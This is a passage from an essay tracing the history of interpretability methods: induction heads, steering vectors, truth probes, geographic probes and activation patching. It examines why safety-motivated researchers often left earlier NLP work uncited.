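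They later discovered that a bug in their software had affected a diagram of how the heads connect. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to several recent tokens. The basic mechanism is unchanged, but this small model is more complicated than it first appeared.

Some models can reach the same result in another way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a mechanism in GPT-2 that uses positions. An earlier head at the second A finds the first A and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. This is very close to how the Neural Turing Machine solved associative recall in 2014.

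### Testing the idea in larger models

In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues make a much bigger claim, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. "In-context learning" usually means a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues measure something broader, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

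They analysed 34 transformers, from one-layer networks to a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Larger models are too complicated for a full analysis of their weights, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens and gave each head two scores:

- The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. It is the average share of attention that the head puts on the tokens that would come next if the sequence continued to repeat.
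- The copying score uses 25 random tokens. It compares how much the head raises the score of the token it attends to with how much it raises the scores of all tokens, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A correction in September 2022 introduced an error into the definition of prefix matching, which now says that the head attends to tokens "followed by" the current token instead of "preceded by" it. The accompanying explanation and examples make the intended meaning clear.

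#### A sudden change in training

In-context learning appeared abruptly in every model with more than one layer. Early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the models' advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A nat is a unit of prediction error on a logarithmic scale. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability on average at the 500th position as at the 50th (e<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 1.49).

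Induction heads formed in the same period as a visible bump in the models' overall training curves. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

The opening of the first Harry Potter book shows the effect on individual words. During the phase change, the model became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. But it became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and induction heads would predict it again.

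Two things that happen at the same time may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key from the position before it:

new key<sub>*j*</sub> = *s* × key<sub>*j*</sub> + (1 − *s*) × key<sub>*j*−1</sub>

Training sets *s*, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. The change gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models with it developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. To test a mechanism that ordinary transformers learn, Olsson and colleagues in effect built part of it into the model by hand, as NLP researchers had done a few years before.

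#### Removing heads

The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations. In each, Olsson and colleagues removed a single head from one of the small models at some stage of training. In models without feedforward layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. For most other heads, removal increased measured in-context learning, probably because the model then predicted less from general knowledge and had more to gain from context.

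Olsson and colleagues' main ablation test removes a head's output while holding every attention pattern fixed. It therefore can't measure what a previous-token head contributes to an induction head, because the previous-token head contributes by changing the induction head's attention. They report results for full ablations separately.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested both heads in the circuit in comments published with the paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches recovered about 65%, and including matches of two tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student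 in Amsterdam, also found heads in public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models that fitted the definition.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, and the table gives their overall grades.

| Claim | Small models without feedforward parts | Small models with them | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
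| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades are candid, though "medium" seems generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The paper includes no ablations of those models and only 14 or 15 snapshots of each one's training. Its authors also name a serious alternative explanation. Heads in different layers may learn to work together in many ways during the phase change, and induction may be only one of them.

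#### More than literal copying

Three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model suggest how induction could explain more than repetition. One repeats text word for word. Another helps translate into French or German by attending to the word in an earlier English sentence that should be translated next. A third handles an artificial task with lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

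All three also fit the definition on random tokens, though not equally well:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends to the right tokens but copies them only weakly. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further. If so, the head only partly explains how the model translates. Olsson and colleagues chose the three heads as examples, so these cases show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

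### The missing copy models

Both Anthropic papers acknowledge earlier studies of attention heads. Elhage and colleagues say that their work "follows the lead of several previous papers" and recommend a review of research on BERT. Olsson and colleagues cite Clark and Voita, among others, but not Kovaleva, and write that researchers widely accept that previous-token heads form in many language models.

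The 2022 paper's 51 references include none of the six copy mechanisms described above, from the Neural Turing Machine to the pointer-generator network, nor the 2018 study of copying in LSTMs. Olsson and colleagues did look for older work that resembled induction. They point out that attention in early translation and speech recognition models often falls on whatever the model is about to translate or transcribe, and cite a paper on each. But these precedents are less similar to induction than the neural cache, which looks for an earlier context like the current one and predicts the word that followed it.

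The charge of a missing citation therefore holds for the 2022 paper. Citing the cache would also have helped its argument. Olsson and colleagues expected transformers to be better than LSTMs at in-context learning on ordinary text, and considered induction heads a major reason. Grave and colleagues had already given LSTMs a similar ability by adding an external cache, which improved their predictions.

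A search for "induction head" won't turn up "associative recall" or "neural cache", but other researchers soon linked induction to associative recall. In December 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested a new kind of language model on an induction task and an associative recall task, and treated the two as similar.

### An old algorithm and a new finding

Saphra and Wiegreffe are right that explaining how two heads work together went beyond earlier studies of single heads, such as the one by Kovaleva and colleagues. The 2019 studies had found one half of the circuit, the previous-token head, but nobody could have worked out its purpose from that half alone. It seems trivial until one knows that a later head uses its output to search the text. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about that later head, the induction head, whose attention pattern shows where it attends but not how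 it finds the place.

However, Saphra and Wiegreffe compare induction heads only with other work on attention heads. The copy models are a closer precedent because they anticipated the algorithm itself. By 2016, NLP researchers knew that a language model predicts better if it looks for similar earlier contexts and copies what followed. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as a kind of nearest-neighbour method, which also describes the neural cache well.

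The two kinds of research still answer different questions. Grave and colleagues designed their cache, so they already knew how it worked. Elhage and colleagues showed how the parts of a trained transformer copied in a way that nobody had designed. The closest precedent for their work is the 2014 analysis of associative recall, in which Graves and colleagues also worked out what a trained network had learned. But Graves and colleagues had built content lookup and a shift into their network's memory, so it only had to learn to use the two together. The transformer had to learn the equivalent of both using general-purpose attention heads.

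The research on induction heads also added a detailed account of when the mechanism forms during training, and ablations that connect it to how well a model uses context. "Rediscovery" fits the rule that induction heads follow, if Anthropic's researchers reached it without drawing on the copy models, but not their explanation of how transformers carry out the rule.

Even that explanation is incomplete by one strict standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers want mechanistic interpretability to cover the whole path from input to output. An induction head is only one part of that path, and a full account of how a model continues "ABABA" would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern. The 2022 paper could not give one for large models, which later research has concentrated on.

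### How much in-context learning do they explain?

Olsson and colleagues report that, after the phase change, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters score about the same on their measure. The larger model predicts much better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. The measure therefore doesn't capture what makes large models so much better at learning a task from examples. Even if induction heads explain most of the score, they may explain much less of that ability.

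The correct completion of the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" is "small", which doesn't occur in the prompt. A head that copied whatever followed the earlier colons would predict "cold" or "short". To answer correctly, a model has to infer that the task is to give opposites.

In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues found attention heads whose outputs seem to represent the task the model is performing. They called the sum of these outputs a function vector. If researchers insert this vector into a different prompt, the model often performs the same task there. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in 12 language models. They removed each kind in turn and found that accuracy on tasks learned from examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models.

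Some induction heads also represent the task, which complicates the comparison. Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova reported in 2024 that removing a small share of the induction heads from two large models badly damaged their ability to continue abstract patterns. Such a test may also remove heads that represent the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore tested removing only the induction heads outside this overlap, and the effect was much smaller.

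Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during training and found that many function vector heads began as induction heads. They suggest that induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. This would explain why Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning appear together with induction heads, even if other heads account for most in-context learning in a fully trained model.

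A second study from 2025, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, divides induction into two kinds. Some heads copy single tokens, as in the original account. Others copy whole words as units of meaning, and these matter for tasks such as translating a word. When Feucht and colleagues removed the heads that copy tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. This may help explain the translation head from 2022, which found the right word but scored only 0.20 for copying tokens.

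Kerem Sahin and colleagues tested whether models need literal copying to develop other kinds of in-context learning (*In-Context Learning Without Copying*, 2025). They trained models without training them to predict any token that an induction head could have predicted. These models copied much less than ordinary ones but did about as well on tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. Induction may therefore help a model acquire more abstract in-context learning, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest, without being necessary for it.

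## Steering vectors, probes and activation patching

Researchers can use a direction in a model's activations to learn what the model has encoded, by measuring how far an activation points along it. They can also add the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, which they call steering. NLP researchers had worked on both ideas before safety-motivated researchers took them up in 2022 and 2023.

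### From word analogies to steering

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig solved analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", they would calculate

king − man + woman

and look for the word whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. Two invented dimensions, one for royalty and one for gender, show why this can work. If king is (1, 1), man is (0, 1) and woman is (0, −1), the result is (1, −1), which is where "queen" should be. Real word vectors are less tidy, and the method answered almost 40% of the grammatical analogies in their test. It also gets some help, because the search ignores the three words in the question. Linzen showed in 2016 that without this rule the nearest word is often one of those three.

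Word-vector analysis of this kind also had precedents before 2013. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to studies of vectors built from word counts, some from the 2000s.

Adding word vectors only produces another word vector. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did similar arithmetic inside a running model. They froze the smallest GPT-2 and looked for a vector *z* that would make it write one particular sentence when they added *z* to its activations. Starting from random numbers, they adjusted *z* by gradient descent to maximise

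Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *z*)

which is the log-probability of the whole sentence. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with the target sentence, vectors added at every position in a middle layer scored 100. Vectors added to the embeddings scored 34, and vectors added just before the output scored 7.

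They then combined the vectors of different sentences. They took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, found a vector for each, and averaged the two groups. To make a negative sentence positive, they changed its vector to

*z* + λ(average positive *z* − average negative *z*)

With λ at 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". The opposite change worked less well. At 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste, and it took a λ of 2 to produce "the taste is unpleasant". Overall, the method did about as well as several autoencoders built for such tasks.

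Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, left out the gradient descent. They ran a larger GPT-2 on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. While the model was processing a user's prompt, they added a multiple of the difference to its activations *h*:

*h* + *c*(*h*<sub>Love</sub> − *h*<sub>Hate</sub>)

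The unmodified model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the love vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In a more systematic test, the team generated 200 completions of a neutral prompt for each layer. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer put wedding words in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. The same kind of vector barely affected the model's answers to unrelated factual questions.

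The method worked less well when the team added "Love" without subtracting "Hate". The team also spent an hour trying by hand to find a vector that made the model speak French, but did not find one.

In October 2023 Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the paper on "representation engineering" that Belinkov complained about. They used many pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they tell the model to be honest or dishonest. They took the difference in activations for each pair and found the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. They used this direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model.

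The first principal component of the activation differences between paired prompts can reveal a direction that their average misses. Suppose that honesty changes the first of two activations by 2, while irrelevant differences between the prompts change the second by 1. If nobody records which prompt in each pair is the honest one, the differences might be (2, 1), (−2, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, −1). Their average is 0, but they vary most along the first axis, so the first principal component lies along it. The component doesn't indicate which end of the axis stands for honesty, so researchers need a few labelled examples to determine that.

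| Method | Where the vectors come from | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Word analogies, 2013 | Trained word vectors | king − man + woman, then the nearest word |
| Sentence steering, 2022 | Gradient descent, once per sentence | *z* + λ(average positive *z* − average negative *z*) |
| Activation addition, 2023 | Activations on two prompts | *h* + *c*(*h*<sub>Love</sub> − *h*<sub>Hate</sub>) |
| Representation engineering, 2023 | Activations on many pairs of prompts | *h* + *cv*, where *v* is the main axis of the differences |

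All four methods find a concept by subtraction, so that step predates the three steering papers. Moving a language model's activations along a direction to change its output also predates them. Giulianelli and colleagues did it with probes in 2018.

Turner's team added a way to get the vector with little computation, and evidence that GPT-2 still works when given sums of activations that never occurred in training. They also found that subtracting the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly" gave a vector that made the model talk about weddings more. A direct comparison with word analogies might suggest that the topic would cancel out, since both sentences are about weddings.

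### What the steering papers cite

Turner and colleagues cannot fairly be accused of omitting earlier work. The first version of their paper already cites Mikolov on word analogies and two 2016 papers that added smiles to generated faces in the same way. It names as an early antecedent a 2020 method by Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues, which uses a classifier to nudge a model's activations while it writes. It credits the pioneering of the approach to Subramani and colleagues and to Evan Hernandez, Belinda Li and Jacob Andreas, the researcher who joked about reinventing probing.

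Their account of the 2022 paper contrasts the vectors they compute with earlier vectors that others learned by gradient descent. It mentions the style transfer but omits that this used a difference of averages, so a reader could conclude that only the newer method uses subtraction.

Subramani and colleagues do not cite Mikolov, although they describe their method as vector arithmetic. On this point, the safety researchers gave a fuller history than the NLP researchers did. Word analogies may have been too familiar in NLP by 2022 to need a reference, but the omission makes the earlier work harder for newcomers to find.

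Kenneth Li and colleagues developed a similar method around the same time as Turner and colleagues. In 2023, Li's group steered models towards truthful answers by using labelled examples to find attention heads that respond differently to true and false statements. Turner and colleagues cite this work and say that it was developed independently.

The case against Zou and Hendrycks is harder to assess because the part of Belinkov's post that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint doesn't name the missing papers. The basic operation in Zou and Hendrycks's paper was not new in October 2023, and the table shows how close it is to its predecessors. Their paper went further by applying it to a wide range of safety questions, including honesty and the pursuit of power, in much larger chat models. Whether the method is the best way to control a model is a separate question. In AxBench, prompting steered models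 better than any of the vector methods did.

The terminology also varies. Subramani's team wrote about "steering vectors", Turner's team about "activation engineering" and Zou's team about "representation engineering". These terms differ somewhat in scope, but they overlap enough that a reader who searches for only one will miss closely related work.

### Probing for truth without labels

A language model may give a false answer even when its activations encode the right one. In 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt tried to read the right answer from the activations by training a probe without labeled answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

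They wrote two versions of each question, such as "Is Lima in Peru? Yes" and "Is Lima in Peru? No". A probe looks at the activations for each version and gives a probability that it is true, *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub>. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

(*p*<sub>yes</sub> + *p*<sub>no</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is 0 only when the probe assigns one of the versions a probability of 0, so it penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything.

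| *p*<sub>yes</sub> | *p*<sub>no</sub> | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. The method can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it cannot identify which group is "yes" without outside information.

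A probe could also get a low loss by checking whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each one, and did the same for the "No" versions. This removes what the activations in each group have in common.

The probe was about 4% more accurate than asking the models directly, averaged across six models and ten sets of questions. It stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made a model answer wrongly.

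Casper preferred the name "contrastive probing" and also objected to the word "unsupervised". He would call the method self-supervised, because it depends on pairs of true and false statements that the researcher constructs. Self-supervised methods take their training signal from the data instead of from human labels.

The results lend some support to his preferred name. Burns and colleagues had also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and uses the first principal component of these differences as a classifier. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that this reached 97% of the accuracy of the full method, so most of the accuracy came from the contrasting pairs and little from the consistency loss. The simpler method is also very similar to the one Zou and colleagues used a year later.

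This makes Casper's complaint about the name more than the nitpick he called it, because the official name draws attention to the part of the method that mattered least. He listed earlier work on unsupervised probing that the paper didn't cite, but none of it used logical consistency as a training signal, so that part may well have been new. The case is also an awkward example of a dispute between two communities, since Klein is a prominent NLP professor.

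### What the truth probes find

The loss does not depend on which answers are true. Suppose that half of the questions, chosen at random, contain the word "banana". A probe that gave (1, 0) to every question with "banana" and (0, 1) to every other question would have a loss of 0, the lowest possible, but its answers would be no more accurate than guessing.

In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a general version of this point and tested it. They added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, and the probes often sorted the prompts by the added word instead of by the answer. When they had a character called Alice state an opinion in the prompt, the probes often tracked that instead. Simpler methods that used the same pairs had the same problem. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that truth probes, including those of Burns and colleagues,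 failed to generalise in basic ways, for example from plain statements to negated ones.

These results show that a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found the truth. Someone still has to check the probe's answers, but the method was meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. The results don't show that the original probes had found something other than the answer, because the original prompts contained no such distractions.

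NLP researchers had already confronted a similar problem with ordinary probes. A powerful probe can learn a task by itself, in which case its success reveals little about the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this, which they called a control task. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same throughout, so that "cat" might always have tag 7. Such tags have nothing to do with language, and a probe can do well only by memorising them. They then calculated

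selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 70% on random tags would have a selectivity of 27 points. If it scored 93% on random tags instead, its selectivity would be only 4 points, suggesting that it could have reached 97% on parts of speech by memorisation.

Judging probes by selectivity rather than accuracy can change a conclusion. Hewitt and Liang tested two layers of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. Probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second were much more selective. This difference in selectivity made it unclear which layer represented parts of speech better.

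Their test would not have directly caught the weakness in contrast-consistent search, because that method uses no labels to replace with random tags, and a probe can't memorise answers it never receives. But Farquhar's test with added words uses the same reasoning. In both tests, researchers introduce a property they know is meaningless and check whether the method picks it up. A team that took the older debate seriously would have had good reason to try something like this before trusting the probe. In this case, Saphra and Wiegreffe are right that newer probes share the weaknesses of older ones.

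### Maps in the statistics of words

In October 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent where places are. They gave Llama 2 models place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. The probes worked for places around the world, in the United States and, less accurately, within New York City. Similar probes predicted dates for historical figures, works of art and news headlines. Some individual neurons also tracked location or time.

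Fourteen years earlier, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan had obtained a map of the United States from newspaper text without a neural network. They used latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of how often words occur in different texts into a vector for each word. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the 50 largest American cities on a plane so that cities with similar vectors were close together. The positions correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes. Counting how often the cities' names occurred together gave a similar result.

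Multidimensional scaling can build a map from distances alone, without coordinates. If the text puts three cities at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another, they must form a right-angled triangle. The distances fix the map's shape but not which way is north, so it may come out rotated or reversed.

The 2009 result makes the 2023 one less surprising, because if word statistics contain a rough map, a model trained to predict words could learn it. It also limits what the newer result can prove. Gurnee and Tegmark presented their findings as evidence against the view that language models learn only superficial statistics, but Louwerse and Zwaan had shown that fairly superficial statistics are enough for a rough map.

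The two studies still made different discoveries. Louwerse and Zwaan showed that the information is in the text, but not that a particular model extracts it or stores it in a form that a linear probe can read. Gurnee and Tegmark showed both, for tens of thousands of places instead of 50, and their result held when they changed the prompt.

However, their probes had an advantage over the older method because they were trained on the true coordinates of many places. Testing a probe on unseen places rules out simple memorisation, which Hewitt and Liang's control tasks were designed to detect. It doesn't rule out a subtler shortcut, in which the model represents only which country a place is in and the probe learns where each country is.

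Suppose one country has two cities, at latitudes 40° and 42°, and another has two, at 60° and 62°. A probe using only each city's country would predict 41° for the first two and 61° for the others. Its squared errors would total 4, compared with 404 for always predicting the overall average of 51°. It would therefore explain 1 − 4/404, or 99%, of the variation in latitude without any information about where a city is within its country.

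Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries or states out of the training data. Predictions for those places became much worse but remained better than chance, so the probes had relied partly, though apparently not entirely, on knowing the region.

Yoav Artzi's remark about an ability that was "likely not new" can't count as an accusation against Gurnee and Tegmark, because Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint his post without saying what prompted it. The possible link to Gurnee and Tegmark's work is that he mentioned a "florida" example in a 2014 paper on word vectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite Louwerse and Zwaan, but only as an early source of methods for analysing word vectors. The charge that fits best is that the finding is partly old, and it applies more to the existence of a map in language than to the map's form inside a transformer.

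### Where activation patching came from

The last case is activation patching, which Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, wrongly credited to Meng and colleagues. In his example, a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with the corresponding one from "The Eiffel Tower is in", and measures how far the prediction moves from Rome to Paris. Suppose the model's score for Paris minus its score for Rome is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt, and 2 after the patch. The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points separating the two prompts, so that activation carries much of the relevant information.

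Vig and colleagues had used activation patching in 2020 to study gender bias. They compared prompts such as "The nurse said that" and "The man said that", transferred the activations of particular neurons or attention heads, and measured the change in the model's preference between "he" and "she". Meng and colleagues later introduced a variant called causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores activations. Nanda describes this variant separately but also credits the general method to Meng and colleagues' paper, even though that paper cites Vig's earlier work.

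Causal abstraction, the test that Geiger and colleagues developed, also relies on patching. For example, the hypothesis might be that certain neurons in a network that adds three numbers store the sum of the first two. To test this, researchers run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but patch in those neurons' activations from 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change to 9 + 3 = 12.

Causal scrubbing would instead patch in activations from 0 + 3 + 8, where the first two numbers also add up to 3, so the answer should stay 6. Causal scrubbing would also randomise everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The two methods share their basic operation and purpose, but causal scrubbing checks that the answer stays the same, while the other method checks for a predicted change.

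## Why earlier work went uncited

Readers can tell from a reference list that a paper is missing, but not why. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) write in *Citation Amnesia* that authors may leave out work on purpose, forget it, or never have heard of it, especially if it comes from another field. Safety-motivated researchers have admitted to the last two. One of the people behind causal scrubbing said they had forgotten to cite Geiger's group, and Elhage and colleagues thanked readers for pointing out papers on superposition that they had missed.

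Three broader explanations could account for the gaps. All three may be partly true, but they lead one to expect different things.

| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| The two communities published in separate places | Each misses the other's work, and authors fill gaps once outsiders read what they wrote |
| The newer authors didn't know the older literature | They cite fields they know and miss closer work in fields they don't |
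| The newer authors knew it but thought their question was different | They can name the older work and say how theirs differs |

### Separate venues

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the newer community shared its findings on blogs and forums, on the chat services Slack and Discord, and at invitation-only workshops. Its members could still read NLP papers, which ACL puts online for free, but no reviewer checked for missing citations when they wrote a forum post or published on their team's own website. ACL reviewers have a reason to check, because failing to cite relevant earlier work can count against a submission under ACL's rules.

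*Toy Models of Superposition* fits this explanation well. Its first version didn't cite Arora and colleagues, and the authors added the citation after readers objected. An NLP reviewer might have prompted them to add it before publication.

Reviewers also miss earlier work, however. The 2022 paper on steering vectors by Subramani and colleagues passed ACL's own review without citing Mikolov's work on word analogies. When safety researchers began submitting papers, they mostly chose general machine learning conferences, where reviewers may know no more about word vectors than the authors do.

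### The argument against publishing

Some safety researchers had a principled reason not to publish widely. Understanding neural networks better can also help people build more powerful ones, so interpretability research might speed up dangerous capabilities more than it helps with safety.

In December 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues released H3, the new kind of language model they had tested on an induction task. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* used H3 as its example. It said H3 probably wouldn't bring advanced AI much closer, but still called that risk a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research.

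H3 also helped prompt the best-known discussion of the question, Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023). They thought that research on the insides of particular networks had so far led to very few gains in capability, though perhaps only because it wasn't yet good enough to be useful. They recommended "differential publishing" rather than general secrecy, with researchers first showing risky work to a few trusted people and publishing the rest widely. They considered mechanistic interpretability especially suitable for academic venues because it is less speculative than other safety research and overlaps with established fields.

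The people they consulted disagreed with one another:

- Nate Soares, a safety researcher, would ideally have had a large community that shared its research internally and kept it from the rest of the world.
- Neel Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, and mostly wanted to publish. He thought newcomers worried far too much about the danger.
- Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it at all. He also pointed out that many methods that make a network easier to interpret make it perform worse.

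In the comments, one reader praised Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but said publishing it had probably been harmful. Another thought interpretability researchers published too little for wider audiences, for example at conferences.

These opinions are good evidence that some people held back. But the accusations are that safety researchers failed to cite earlier work, and researchers who don't publish can still read everyone else's papers. At most, secrecy could reduce the number of outsiders who notice a gap, because it limits what they can learn about safety research. It explains even less about the gaps in *Zoom In*, the Conjecture post and the Anthropic papers, because these were all public.

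### ACL's rule on preprints

ACL had its own rule that may have kept people away. Starting in 2018, authors could not post a version of their paper under their own names, or update an existing one, from a month before the submission deadline until the conference announced its decision. The rule covered unrefereed papers posted anywhere online, not only on preprint servers. It was meant to stop reviewers from finding out whose work they were judging.

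Suppose the deadline was 15 June and decisions came on 20 August. A team that finished its paper on 1 June had to wait more than 11 weeks to post it, unless it withdrew the submission. Authors who posted before 15 May could leave that version online but couldn't revise it during the summer. This would have been a nuisance for researchers used to posting results at once and correcting them when readers commented.

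On 12 January 2024, ACL adopted a policy that, starting with the 15 February deadline, let authors post and discuss their work under their own names at any time. The submission itself still had to be anonymous.

To see what happened after the rule changed, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026), in *The Double Bind*, checked which of 46,923 papers from ACL venues had a preprint online before the submission deadline. The share rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. Preprints were already becoming more common, so the rule change may not account for the whole increase, but the fact that the share nearly doubled within a year suggests that the old rule had kept many authors from posting before the deadline.

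These figures describe people who published with ACL anyway. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's own judgement, the rule also discouraged safety researchers from submitting. That is plausible, but like secrecy, the rule would affect where people publish and only indirectly what they cite.

### Unfamiliar literature

Safety researchers' papers often cite distant fields, which suggests that the researchers did not simply ignore everyone outside their circle. The Conjecture team credited neuroscience and signal processing with sparse coding but cited no NLP work. Cunningham and colleagues mentioned the visual cortex but left out word vectors. Elhage and colleagues discussed neural codes and compressed sensing at length, but not the NLP paper that had already used the word "superposition" for word senses. In all three cases, the missing work was closer to the topic than some of the work they cited. One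 would expect this of people who read widely but had not come from NLP.

Many safety-motivated interpretability researchers had come from outside NLP. The Circuits researchers, for example, started with image recognition. Saphra found that ICML papers in 2020 referred to the main vision conference far more often than to ACL conferences, so a machine learning researcher could easily have had little contact with NLP. But that finding is about ICML papers in general, so we can't tell from it what Olah's or Elhage's team had read.

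Others came from outside machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many joined because they feared that language models might threaten humanity's survival, and that since 2021 the training programme MATS has been a main way in for people with no background in the field.

Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides and tutorials often begin their survey of language models in 2021 or 2022, and cite three examples from 2023 and 2024. A newcomer who relied on such a guide would miss nearly all the early work on probes and attention heads. In his glossary, Nanda suggests looking up missing terms on Google or on the Alignment Forum, one of the safety community's own websites. He also recommends two older academic papers on what interpretability means, but a search of the forum will mostly return posts by the same community.

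Casper reported that he had often heard people in the safety community advise junior researchers to start on projects rather than read much of the literature. He agreed that nothing replaces experience with projects, but thought the advice would leave people with blind spots. He had also heard people divide the field into mechanistic and "traditional" interpretability, and use the second term somewhat dismissively.

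This account comes from one well-placed observer, who doesn't say how many people gave the advice or how many followed it. One way to test the advice's effect would be to compare the reference lists of newcomers with those of experienced researchers, but neither Casper nor Saphra and Wiegreffe did this.

The advice and the short reading lists can't explain the most prominent gaps. Experienced researchers led the Anthropic papers, and the three guides that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite came out after *Toy Models* and the work on induction heads. The guides more likely led later researchers to miss the same earlier work. Dan Klein, an NLP professor, co-wrote the paper on contrast-consistent search, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for its gaps too.

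### Old papers under other names

New terms can make earlier work hard to find, even for someone looking for it. Two common ways to find earlier work are searching for a term and following a paper's references. Both fail for the neural cache, because a search for "induction head" misses it and the 2022 paper on induction heads doesn't cite it.

The second route works for sparse autoencoders. A reader of Cunningham and colleagues can get to Faruqui and Arora in two steps, through Yun's work on BERT. The same reader would not get even as far as Yun from the Conjecture post, which cites no NLP papers. A single citation can therefore determine whether people who start from a newer paper can reach a whole earlier literature.

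A researcher who coins a term can't find earlier work by searching for it, because nobody has used it before. To find older work on what she calls a polysemantic neuron, she has to guess that other people wrote about "entanglement". The best way to know that is to have read some of that work already. Researchers who don't know the earlier work therefore tend to rename its ideas, and the new names tend to keep others from finding it.

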